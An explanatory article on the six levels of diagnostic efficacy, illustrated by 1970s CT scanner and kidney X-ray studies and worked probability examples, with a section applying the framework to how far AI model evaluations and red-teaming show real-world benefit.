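# Levels of diagnostic efficacy, from technical quality to benefit for society, and how far AI evaluations reach

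## The six levels at which a test can work

Diagnostic efficacy is the benefit that a medical test can bring when doctors use it under good conditions. It is a separate subject from the efficacy of treatments because a test result does not itself heal the patient. When a scan shows a tumour, any benefit to the patient comes later, from a doctor's decision to start, change or cancel a treatment. Medical testing "rarely improves health outcomes directly", according to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of the guidance that public bodies use to judge whether a technology's benefits justify its costs and harms.

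An accurate test can fail to help anyone. The doctor may not believe the result, or may have no treatment to offer. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) sorted the ways a test can succeed into six levels, from the technical quality of an image to the costs and benefits for society. They built on a three-level scheme that American radiologists drew up in the 1970s, and hospitals, insurers and researchers still use the six-level version.

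A similar gap exists in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and governments run AI evaluations to measure what a model can do or whether it tends to behave unsafely. An evaluation can measure a model very well and still have no effect on whether people are harmed.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the odds of illness

To measure how accurate a test is, researchers need to know who really has the condition. They use a reference standard, often called the "gold standard", which is the best available independent way to establish whether the condition is present. *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, a chapter from the US National Academies, gives the example of the stress electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart during exercise. Researchers checked its results against coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

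Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In an invented example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It detects 90 of the ill patients and misses 10. Of the 900 healthy patients, 810 test negative and 90 test positive by mistake, so half of the 180 positive results belong to healthy people.

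The overall share of correct results hides this. It is 90% here, but a doctor who declared all 1,000 patients healthy without testing them would also be right 900 times. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) makes the same point with a rarer disease: if 1% of the people screened have it, calling everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

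odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the condition is present, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For a positive result it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Before the test, the odds of illness are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. This is a probability of 50%, the same as the count of 90 in 180. For a negative result the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, about 0.11, and the probability of illness falls from 10% to 1.2% (10 patients in 820).

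Such figures depend on which patients the researchers chose to test. Early studies of radionuclide ventriculography, a heart scan that uses a radioactive tracer, found that its specificity for coronary artery disease was 93%. Later work found 49%, and *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* attributes the difference to bias in how the early studies selected patients. If sensitivity were 90%, this drop in specificity would reduce the likelihood ratio of a positive result from about 13 to less than 2.

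Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the reader's threshold for calling a test positive. Metz describes two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms, X-rays of the breast. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality, and so finds more cancers than the other but also sends more healthy women for biopsies. That radiologist has higher sensitivity and lower specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve deals with this problem by plotting sensitivity against the rate of false positives for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a reader shown one ill and one healthy patient, each picked at random, correctly identifies the ill one.

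### From the image to society

Strictly speaking, efficacy is a technology's benefit under good conditions, and effectiveness is its benefit in ordinary use. A scan may do well in a trial where specialists read every image and do worse in a busy hospital at night. Fryback and Thornbury's levels are levels of efficacy, though writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two terms (Metz, for example, treats them as synonyms for simplicity).

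Level 1, technical efficacy, is whether a test's reading is physically accurate and comes out the same when repeated. For imaging, the measures include resolution, noise and contrast. An early study might scan cadavers to see how well the machine shows anatomy in different parts of the body. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, which applies the six levels to reading patients' DNA, describes this level as whether the test measures, in the laboratory, what it is meant to measure.

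At Level 2, diagnostic accuracy, researchers ask whether the test result separates patients who have the disorder from those who do not. They measure this with sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve.

Level 3, diagnostic thinking efficacy, concerns whether a test result changes the doctor's estimate of what is wrong. Researchers can ask doctors for a probability before and after they see the result, or count the cases in which doctors found the result helpful. Metz points out that anyone who knows a test's accuracy and how common the disease is can calculate how far the odds should move, but only an empirical study can show how far doctors' estimates actually move.

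Level 4, therapeutic efficacy, is a test's effect on treatment, usually measured as the share of patients whose treatment differs from what the doctor would have chosen without the result. A large share proves little unless the changes are of a kind that can help, so *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* recommends that researchers specify which changes they expect to benefit patients rather than just count all changes.

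A test works at level 5, patient outcome efficacy, if it makes patients healthier. Researchers measure deaths, illness and quality of life, often combined into quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. In Metz's view, showing this benefit definitively takes a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to have the test or go without it. Such trials can face formidable practical, statistical and ethical problems.

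Level 6, societal efficacy, concerns whether a test's benefits justify its total cost to everyone who pays for it. A scanner that helps its patients a little may use up money that would have helped other patients more. The standard tool is cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost and outcome of one test with those of another test or of no test.

Fryback and Thornbury held that efficacy at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for efficacy at the levels above. There is strong evidence that it is not sufficient. *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* cites randomised trials of emergency endoscopy, in which doctors look through a flexible tube for the source of bleeding in the stomach or gullet. The examination gave doctors more diagnostic information but did not change how often they operated, how long patients stayed in hospital or how many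 died. When the chapter appeared, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could already detect the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis better than any other method, but no effective therapy for the disease existed, so knowing the extent of the lesions played no part in choosing a treatment. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* makes the general point with a hypothetical test that is 99% accurate but does not benefit patients because there is no treatment.

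Even a change of treatment is weak evidence of better health. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* reports an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, which found that a test's effects on later tests and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients' outcomes. Success at Level 4 therefore gave researchers no basis for predicting success at Level 5.

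The "logically necessary" claim needs qualifying. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* notes that a new test may be no more accurate than the old one and still leave patients better off because it is quicker, safer or easier to get. A correct negative result may also relieve a patient's anxiety without changing any treatment, which is a benefit at Level 5 without one at Level 4 if peace of mind counts as an outcome. The claim holds best for benefits that reach the patient through treatment, and for tests with at least some accuracy, though not necessarily more than the tests they replace. Whether researchers must also study the levels in order is a separate dispute.

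### One test followed through the levels

The invented test can illustrate all six levels. Suppose that its readings are clear and repeatable (Level 1) and that it produces the 90 true and 90 false positives already counted (Level 2). After a positive result, a doctor who reasons by Bayes' rule would raise their estimate of the probability of illness from 10% to 50% (Level 3). Suppose also that doctors act on only 60% of positive results, because some distrust the test and others think 50% is too low to justify treatment. Because they cannot tell the true positives from the false ones, they treat 54 ill and 54 healthy patients (Level 4).

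The treatment helps one in ten of the ill people who receive it and harms one in fifty of the healthy. The test found 90 of the 100 ill patients, and on average 5.4 of them benefit from the treatment, while about 1.1 healthy people are harmed. If one harm offsets one benefit, the net gain is 4.3 people for every 1,000 tested, compared with treating nobody (Level 5).

If each test costs $100 and each treatment costs $2,000, the total is $316,000, or about $73,000 for each person helped on balance (Level 6). Whether that is a good use of money depends on what else it could buy.

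The whole calculation fits in one line:

net gain = N × a × [p × sensitivity × b − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × h]

N is the number of people tested, and a is the share of positive results on which doctors act. The share of people who are ill is p. Treatment has a chance b of helping an ill person and a chance h of harming a healthy one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Helped | Harmed | Net gain per 1,000 |
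|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Sensitivity and specificity rise to 99% | 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| Doctors act on every positive result | 9.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Treatment helps one in five of the ill | 10.8 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Treatment helps nobody | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

Making the test nearly perfect would add less benefit than improving the treatment or having doctors act on every result. If fewer than about 22 people in 1,000 are ill, the test does more harm than good, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Because *a* multiplies everything inside the brackets, the test's net benefit or net harm grows when doctors trust it more.

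### How people use the levels

Most studies measure only the lower levels. Metz explains that imaging research concentrates on accuracy (Level 2) because it is the lowest level that includes human readers and often the highest at which rigorous methods are practical. People care more about the upper levels, but the lower ones are almost always easier to measure reliably.

Medical software shows the same pattern. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues adapted the six levels to AI products that help radiologists interpret images (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2021). They examined 100 products that vendors could legally sell in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, 65% of which dealt with the software's accuracy on its own. Only 18 products had any evidence at Level 3 or above.

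How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may suffice for a product that takes over a measurement from a radiologist, and that further trials might only raise its price. An insurer may reasonably want more. *Beyond Accuracy*, an article on tests for infectious diseases, reports that in the United States, trials run before a laboratory test goes on sale mostly give the regulator evidence at Levels 1 and 2, which may not satisfy payers such as the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. This federal body runs public health insurance and draws on the six levels among other frameworks. *Evidence Background*, from the American hospital system Intermountain, says that its reviewers decide case by case what level a scan must reach, based on the number of people at risk, the expected effect on their care and the economic impact.

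### The levels applied to AI evaluations

Five searches of preprints found no paper that applies the six levels to evaluations of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Somebody may have done so on a blog or forum, which the searches did not cover. In the radiology study the AI product is the test, but when an AI model is evaluated, the evaluation is the test and the model takes the patient's place.

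Some recent work comes close. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three layers of evidence: results on standardised test sets, observations from particular deployments (which it likens to medical case reports), and systematic knowledge from long studies at many sites. These layers sort evidence by where it comes from, whereas Fryback and Thornbury sort it by what the test achieved. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes a five-layer framework for diagnosing AI models and treats further training as the therapy. One of its case studies examined six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The outcome in that study is the state of the model, while Fryback and Thornbury's upper levels concern effects on people.

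The table translates the six levels. "Decision-maker" means the person or body that acts on a result, such as a developer's leadership or a regulator.

| Level | Question about a medical test | Question about an AI evaluation | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Is the reading clear and repeatable? | Is the score reliable? | Agreement between repeated runs and between graders |
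| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result separate the ill from the healthy? | Does the score classify models correctly? | Sensitivity and specificity against an independent check |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the doctor's estimate change? | Do decision-makers' beliefs about the model change? | Their stated probabilities before and after the result |
| 4. Therapeutic | Does the treatment change? | Does a decision on release or safeguards change? | The decision compared with an earlier recorded plan |
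| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Do fewer of the people affected come to harm? | Rates of harm with and without the evaluation |
| 6. Societal | Do the benefits justify the costs to everyone? | Is there a net benefit to society? | Harm avoided, set against the cost of testing and of delaying useful products |

The analogy is loose in places. A patient who takes a test usually stands to gain from it, while the people whom an AI evaluation might protect are third parties who may never have heard of it. Medical researchers can also estimate a test's accuracy on thousands of patients, but a developer has only a handful of models. If a sample contains two dangerous models and an evaluation flags both, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100%.

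We cannot assume that AI evaluations reach even Level 1. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists judged the safety of language models in mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper proposes minimum standards of reliability for evaluation scores, but warns that a score can meet them without being a valid measure of anything. This is the same point as Fryback and Thornbury's "necessary, but not sufficient."

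Level 2 has two readings, because "classify correctly" can refer to what a model is able to do or to what happens once people use it. If an evaluation tests whether a model can break into computer systems, researchers could check the score against an independent, more thorough attempt to get the model to do it (the capability reading) or against actual break-ins after release (the harm reading). A capable model might never take part in a break-in, perhaps because its safeguards hold or criminals prefer other tools. A positive score for that model would be a true positive on the capability reading but a false positive on the harm reading, so a claim about the evaluation's accuracy means little until the claimant specifies which reading they mean.

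The harm reading is much harder to test than the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between evaluation results and real-world behaviour and harm as an unsolved problem. Real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, most assessments test a single model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that evaluations are still informative and that the useful question is which claims they establish. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some claims can be quantified. If a model gives no harmful answer in 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below about 1%. For a model that answers millions of such prompts, 1% could still mean tens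 of thousands of harmful answers. The paper compares AI evaluation with drug trials, which doctors learned to make larger and stricter after disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Diagnostic research is arguably the closer comparison, because an evaluation, like a scan, is a measurement that protects people only through the decisions that follow it.

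## CT scanners in the 1970s and the first efficacy studies

Radiologists began to sort the efficacy of tests into levels in the early 1970s, and computed tomography (CT), which required an expensive machine, soon gave them an opportunity to apply those levels. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer combines the readings into an image of a thin slice. The skull obscures the brain on an ordinary X-ray film, but a CT image shows the brain's soft tissue clearly enough to reveal many tumours and haemorrhages.

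The British company EMI built the first CT scanner, and a London hospital installed a prototype in 1971. The Mayo Clinic installed the first commercial unit in the United States in June 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, tracked the spread of scanners in two reports. The later one, *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner: An Update* (1981), counts 45 working scanners in the country at the end of 1974 and 475 two years later. In 1977, hospitals and clinics installed about 40 a month. Intensive care, another costly technology, had spread to fewer than 20 hospitals a month at its fastest.

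Money helps explain why CT scanners spread so quickly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978), a typical EMI head scanner cost $410,000 in 1976, and a head examination cost the patient or insurer about $250. The office estimated that a scanner earned its owner a yearly profit of $51,000 to $291,000. Patients had little reason to object to the fee, because insurers and public programmes paid much of it. Americans spent $300 million to $400 million on CT in 1976, and savings on other tests offset only part of that.

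Two Senate committees asked the office to investigate. One of them pointed out that the makers of a new drug had to prove it safe and efficacious before doctors could use it, while no such rule applied to other new technologies. Federal law had covered the safety of medical devices since 1938, and in 1976 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration require makers to prove a device safe and effective before they sold it. Under the 1976 law, a device counts as effective if it does what its maker claims, so a scanner can pass by producing good images even if it doesn't improve patients' health.

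The office found that nobody had completed a well-designed study of CT's efficacy before the machines spread. The National Institutes of Health had started a trial in 1973, but hospitals kept buying scanners while the trial was collecting data. Even so, researchers had studied CT more thoroughly than most devices at the same stage. Their work mainly concerned accuracy, and in most studies head scans led to a correct diagnosis in 80% to 100% of patients.

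These figures are shares of correct results, which can make a test look better than it is, and many of the studies checked the scans only against other tests or the later course of the illness. In one study that used autopsy, a stricter reference standard, the CT diagnosis was at least partly right for 88% of patients but completely right for only 55%. The scanner had shown a third of the lesions that the pathologists found. Another third were too small for it to detect, and it missed the remaining third although they were large enough. The office added that probably no other test of the time would have shown the missing lesions. It found little information about how CT affected treatment or health.

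### The College's three levels

The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, had taken up the problem before CT became a political issue. Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt write in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2009) that the College set up an Efficacy Studies Committee in 1972 under Lee Lusted, a pioneer of research on the efficacy of imaging. A letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), dates the committee's large study of X-ray examinations to 1971. Pilot work may have begun before the College made the committee official.

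The committee distinguished three kinds of efficacy. E-1, diagnostic efficacy, is the change in the probability of a diagnosis once the doctor has the X-ray result. E-2, therapeutic efficacy, is the change in the planned treatment. E-3, outcome efficacy, is whether the examination left the patient better off. The committee held that the fullest measure of efficacy should include the examination's influence on "the final outcome of the episode of ill health", but its researchers began with E-1, which they measured with likelihood ratios.

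The College's scheme had no separate level for accuracy at the bottom. A scan that makes a doctor confident of the wrong diagnosis changes the probability just as much as one that makes the doctor confident of the right one, so researchers need to know how accurate the test is to tell the two apart.

Harvey Fineberg, a health-policy researcher in Boston, and his colleagues used five levels that filled this gap: technical capability, diagnostic accuracy, diagnostic impact, therapeutic impact and patient outcome. Diagnostic impact meant whether the new device replaces other procedures, including exploratory surgery. Fineberg also wrote the editorial for the *American Journal of Roentgenology*'s July 1978 special issue on evaluating CT. He wrote that a diagnostic test is hard to evaluate partly because of "its remoteness from health outcome", and argued that a test's ultimate value is the difference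 it makes to that outcome.

### Four studies of the scanner

In 1977 Fineberg, Bauman and Sosman published a study of 194 consecutive patients who had head scans. They interviewed the patients' doctors before and after the scan, and compared the tests the doctors ordered with those they said they would have needed without it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the doctors changed their treatment plans for 19% of the patients. The share fell to 15% when the researchers counted only patients who could still have benefited, which left out those who soon died. Some doctors ordered a new treatment, others abandoned one, and others planned surgery or radiotherapy more precisely. This is evidence at E-2, the level that became Fryback and Thornbury's Level 4. It does not show whether the new plans were better.

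*Clinical efficacy of computed body tomography* (Wittenberg, Fineberg and colleagues, 1978) also relied on the patients' doctors, and covered the first 184 patients in a study of body scans. The scan improved the doctor's understanding of the illness in 41% of patients, a Level 3 result. It contributed to a change of treatment in 17% and made the planned treatment more precise in another 10%, both Level 4 results. In 43% it reassured the doctor about the treatment already planned. A study that counted only changed treatments would have missed this reassurance, because it changed the doctor's belief but not the treatment.

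The scan contributed to a decision not to operate in 21% of patients for whom doctors had provisionally planned an operation. Avoiding an operation helps patients only if they did not need it, and otherwise harms them. Wittenberg and colleagues concluded that the measured value of CT depends on the clinical problem and on "the level of efficacy on which it is judged".

*Efficacy of computed tomography of the head in changing patient care* (1978) compares all neurological and neurosurgical admissions to Johns Hopkins Hospital in two six-month periods, one before the hospital's CT scanner arrived and one starting six months after it arrived. With CT, doctors used fewer invasive tests. Patients with brain tumours went home eight days sooner, and their care cost over $2,500 less. Care cost more for patients with diseases of the brain's blood vessels, and the diagnostic work-up cost more overall.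 Morbidity and mortality did not change.

In Fryback and Thornbury's terms, the Hopkins scanner succeeded at Level 4, which includes avoiding procedures that a test makes unnecessary, but had no detectable effect on health, which is Level 5. The savings are relevant to Level 6, although a hospital's costs are only part of the costs to society.

The lack of a detected effect on deaths is only weak evidence that the scanner had none. Suppose that 5% of patients died before the scanner arrived. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each period. A study of one hospital over two half-years could easily miss a benefit of that size. The same caution applies to a London hospital where exploratory surgery after head injuries fell from 33% of patients to 2% in the year after the scanner arrived, while mortality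 stayed the same. The London researchers also did not check whether the two groups of patients were comparable.

The fourth study concerns hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Before CT, doctors who suspected it often used pneumoencephalography, in which they injected air into the spinal canal so that the brain's cavities would show up on an X-ray. The procedure required four to ten days in hospital and occasionally killed the patient. *Impact of computed tomography on the care of patients with suspected hydrocephalus* (1978) compares patients admitted before a hospital installed CT with a similar group admitted after. The second group had significantly fewer pneumoencephalograms, and the average cost of diagnosis was 22% lower. The two groups did not differ in their treatment or in their diagnoses on leaving hospital.

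By the College's definitions, this looks like a failure at E-1 and, as far as treatment goes, at E-2, because doctors reached the same diagnoses and gave the same treatments. Patients still benefited because fewer of them went through a dangerous test. A scheme that counts only benefits from better diagnosis and treatment would miss this gain. Fineberg's diagnostic impact captures it by directly measuring what the new test replaces.

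### What doctors say they would have done

The 1977 study relies on doctors' accounts of which tests they would have ordered without CT. In a hypothetical example, doctors say that 30 of 100 patients would have needed an arteriogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye. After the CT scans they order only 10, so the researchers credit CT with sparing 20 patients the procedure. If the doctors would really have ordered only 15 without CT, it spared 5. There is some reason to expect the stated number to be too high, because saying in an interview that a patient would have needed an arteriogram doesn't take up a hospital bed or put the patient at risk, as performing one does.

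The clinical epidemiologist Gordon Guyatt raised objections of this kind. As Lijmer and colleagues summarise them, doctors differ systematically in how readily they say that a test contributed to their decisions, researchers may not learn the doctors' plans before the result arrives, and what doctors say they would do may differ from what they would have done without the technology. In the College's own early research, some doctors refused to write a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray.

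Counting changed treatment plans can also overstate the effect of CT. Without CT, the doctor would probably have ordered an older test and revised the provisional plan after that, so the 19% in the 1977 study may include changes that an arteriogram would have brought about anyway. Such a study compares CT with no further information, but in practice doctors were choosing between CT and the older tests. The hydrocephalus study compared CT with the older tests and found no difference in treatment. A similar study of stroke patients, which the Office of Technology Assessment cites, also found none.

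Hospital records show what doctors actually ordered, but comparing them before and after CT can mislead because use of the older tests was already changing. After CT arrived, arteriograms fell by 15% to 34% in several hospitals, and pneumoencephalograms fell by 20% to 75%. Pneumoencephalography was already declining, so the comparison overstates CT's effect on it. Arteriography had been increasing, so the comparison may understate CT's effect there. The records also show that hospitals performed many more CT scans than they needed to replace the older tests, which interviews about individual patients could not reveal.

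A randomised trial would avoid both problems, because researchers could see what doctors do for patients who don't get CT. But Abrams and McNeil (1978) pointed out that measuring long-term outcome, which they considered the most important criterion, takes carefully controlled studies over many years. They listed short-term measures that researchers could use in the meantime.

CT scanners were also improving quickly. *Observations on the medical efficacy of computed tomography* (Robbins, Pugatch and colleagues, 1978) reviewed 687 scans of the chest and abdomen and found that 16% gave otherwise unavailable information that altered the diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. *Further observations on the medical efficacy of computed tomography* later reviewed 262 scans from a machine that took two seconds instead of two and a half minutes, and found that 36% contributed critical information. It attributed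 the higher figure to the faster machine, but also to more skilful diagnosis, better selection of patients and doctors' greater trust in CT. By the time a trial of the slow scanner reported its results, hospitals might have stopped buying that machine.

### From three levels to six

In September 1979 the American College of Radiology declared that the diagnostic efficacy of CT was no longer in question. The College's own scheme had two levels above diagnostic efficacy, which this claim did not address. In its 1981 update the Office of Technology Assessment found that most evaluations of CT still covered only technical capability and accuracy, and that very few examined patients' outcomes. By then the buying decisions were largely over. The update's last chapter, *Summary and Conclusions*, reports that the United States had 1,471 scanners in May 1980 and that more than 80% of hospitals with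 over 500 beds owned one.

People disagreed about who deserved credit for the idea of levels, which outlasted the dispute over the scanner. The 1978 letter objected that Fineberg's team had used two ideas from the College's project, the hierarchy of levels of efficacy and the use of doctors' own probability estimates to measure a test's effect. The letter attributes both to Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback, who developed and tried them at the University of Michigan between 1971 and 1973. Fryback and Thornbury had therefore worked on the problem for almost twenty years when they published *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* in 1991, in a journal issue in memory of Lusted.

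| College's committee | Fineberg and colleagues | Fryback and Thornbury |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Technical capability | 1. Technical |
| (none) | Diagnostic accuracy | 2. Diagnostic accuracy |
| E-1: change in diagnosis | Diagnostic impact | 3. Diagnostic thinking |
| E-2: change in therapy | Therapeutic impact | 4. Therapeutic |
| E-3: change in outcome | Patient outcome | 5. Patient outcome |
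| (none) | (none) | 6. Societal |

Fryback and Thornbury used the College's three levels as Levels 3, 4 and 5 of their 1991 scheme. They put image quality and diagnostic accuracy below these, as Fineberg's team had done. Fineberg's diagnostic impact and Level 3 share the third row, but the first concerns the tests that doctors order and the second concerns what doctors believe. In the 1991 scheme, a pneumoencephalogram that a patient no longer needs therefore counts at Level 4.

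Neither older scheme had a level for cost, although cost had brought CT to the Senate's attention. In *Advances and dilemmas in computed tomography*, Fineberg (1979) asked how far better images improved patients' health "and at what cost", but he kept this question outside his levels. Fryback and Thornbury made it their sixth level.

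## Kidney X-rays and the measurement of changed beliefs

Fryback and Thornbury had a way to measure a test's effect on what doctors believe long before they called it Level 3. In a 1975 study with the psychologist Ward Edwards at the University of Michigan, they tried the method on the excretory urogram, an X-ray examination of the kidneys and the rest of the urinary tract.

To make a urogram, a doctor injects an X-ray-blocking dye into the patient's blood. The kidneys excrete the dye, usually within 15 to 20 minutes, and X-ray films then show the outline of the urinary tract and any stones or tumours that obstruct it. Americans had about four million urograms in 1970, according to *Four Common X-Ray Procedures* (Wagner and Krieger, 1982), a review for Congress. In a study of almost 33,000 consecutive patients, 1.72% had an acute reaction to the dye and one patient died.

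### From two probabilities to one number

The Michigan study covered 67 patients whom doctors had referred to two outpatient clinics for a urogram. Before the examination, each patient's doctor gave a probability for the most likely diagnosis. The doctor gave a probability again after receiving the result, and the researchers turned both figures into odds and calculated the difference between their logarithms:

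belief change = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

When a doctor's estimate rises from 30% to 80%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4:1. That is an increase by a factor of 9.3, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.97. By Bayes' rule, 9.3 is the likelihood ratio the doctor has in effect assigned to the result, so the measure is called the log-likelihood ratio.

The logarithm gives opposite changes scores of equal size, so a fall from 80% to 30% scores −0.97. Small changes near certainty also get large scores. A move from 99% to 99.9% scores 1.00, slightly more than the move from 30% to 80%, although few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. If a doctor claims to be completely certain, the formula gives no finite score, because the odds are then zero or infinite.

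For 35 of the 67 patients, the size of the change was below 0.5, which Wagner and Krieger interpret as little or no effect. They do not state the base of the logarithm, which determines how large a change 0.5 represents. A doctor's probability estimate could rise from 50% to 75% and still fall below the cut-off in base 10, but only to about 62% with natural logarithms.

The College's later national study included urograms in emergency rooms, and doctors there changed their minds more than those in Michigan. Only 34% of the emergency room urograms scored below 0.75, whereas 52% of those in Michigan scored below the lower cut-off of 0.5. Wagner and Krieger suggest that the studies may have differed in design or in their patients. Patients could make a difference, since in an older series of 200 urograms, half of the patients with a history of colicky pain had abnormal results, compared with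 27.5% of all patients.

About half of the Michigan patients whose doctors reported no change turned out to have essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure not caused by another disease. Their doctors had apparently ordered the urogram to look for renovascular disease, a disorder of the kidney's blood vessels that causes about 10% of hypertension and that surgeons can sometimes correct. Other researchers had found that the urogram was positive in 78.2% of patients with serious renovascular disease on one side and in 11.4% of patients with essential hypertension.

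These figures give a negative urogram a likelihood ratio of 0.218 / 0.886, or about 0.25. If the probability of renovascular disease is 10% before the test, a negative result should lower it to about 2.7% and raise the probability of essential hypertension from 90% to 97.3%. That is a belief change of 0.61 in base-10 log odds. The doctors who reported no change may have reacted too little to the result, or thought that a few percentage points were not worth reporting.

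Wagner and Krieger point out that a doctor may reasonably order a test to rule out a disease that is rare but dangerous to miss, even though most patients' probabilities will change little. They call the results "virtually meaningless" without separate figures for patients with hypertension and for everyone else. To decide whether to screen people with hypertension, researchers had to study what happened to the patients afterwards. One such analysis estimated that screening with urograms, followed by surgery where suitable, cost $56,000 for each additional patient kept well.

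### Why doctors would not state a treatment plan

The Michigan researchers originally wanted to measure how much the urogram influenced treatment, which is now Level 4, but doctors in the study refused to write a treatment plan before the X-ray. Lijmer and colleagues give the example of a patient with blood in the urine.

The refusal is understandable. Blood in the urine can come from a stone, a tumour or an infection, which need different treatments. A doctor who routinely orders a urogram to tell them apart has no plan for treating the patient without one, and a plan made up for the researchers would be a poor baseline. But the doctor can still estimate before the X-ray that a stone is, say, 30% likely. Researchers can therefore measure how a routine test changes a doctor's beliefs even when they cannot measure how it changes treatment.

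Lijmer and colleagues write that the committee consequently deferred all attempts to measure "thinking efficacy". But the 1978 letter, *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination*, reports that it had completed the diagnostic-thinking phase of its national study. The committee presumably put off the treatment phase instead.

Measuring changes in doctors' beliefs is an imperfect substitute for measuring changes in treatment, because a large change in belief can leave the treatment plan unchanged. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, another publication of the US National Academies, gives an example. Some patients who may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many doctors say they would give these patients anti-clotting drugs even if the probability of an embolism were as low as 5% to 10%.

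A doctor with that threshold would treat the patient at both 30% and 80%, so a test that moves the estimate from one to the other does not change the treatment. A fall from 12% to 3% has a smaller score (0.64, ignoring the sign) but crosses the threshold and spares the patient the drugs. To judge whether a change in belief matters, one has to know the probability at which the doctor would act.

### When a changed belief is a worse one

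The main objection to the Michigan measure is that a changed belief is not necessarily more accurate. If a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease rises from 30% to 80%, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.97 whether or not the patient has the disease. To tell whether the estimate improved, researchers need a measure that also accounts for whether the patient has the disease.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared error of a probability:

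Brier score = (stated probability − truth)²

The score is the squared difference between the estimated probability of disease and the truth, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, so a lower score is better. Raising the estimate from 30% to 80% reduces the score from 0.49 to 0.04 if the patient has the disease, but increases it from 0.09 to 0.64 if the patient does not.

A doctor who is sometimes wrong may still be improving on average, so researchers should score many patients together. For a group of patients whose doctors all make the same move, a little algebra gives:

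average fall in error = (after − before) × (2 × share who are ill − before − after)

For the move from 30% to 80%, this is zero when 55% of the patients are ill, the midpoint between the two estimates. If more than 55% are ill, the doctors' new estimates are better than the old ones, and if fewer are, the doctors would have done better to ignore the test.

Doctors do sometimes overreact this badly. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* surveyed primary care practitioners and residents (doctors in specialist training), who estimated probabilities in several clinical scenarios before and after a test result. The study calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's answers, as the Michigan team had done, and compared it with the ratio that the scientific evidence supports.

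| Test result | Median ratio implied by practitioners' answers | Ratio supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive exercise stress test (poor blood supply to the heart) | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Negative exercise stress test | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Positive mammogram (breast cancer) | 44.3 | 13.0–33.0 |
| Negative mammogram | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Positive chest X-ray (pneumonia) | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Negative chest X-ray | 0.3 | 0.3 |
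| Positive urine culture (urinary infection) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Negative urine culture | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the Michigan measure, a positive stress test scores 1.32, above a positive urine culture at 0.95, but the evidence supports a score of at most 0.43 for the stress test. Suppose a patient has a 20% probability of heart disease before a positive stress test. A likelihood ratio of 21 (a score of 1.32) raises that probability to 84%, while a ratio of 2.7 (a score of 0.43) raises it to only 40%. If 40% of such patients are ill, doctors who estimate 84% have an average Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.28 they would have had if they had never seen the result.

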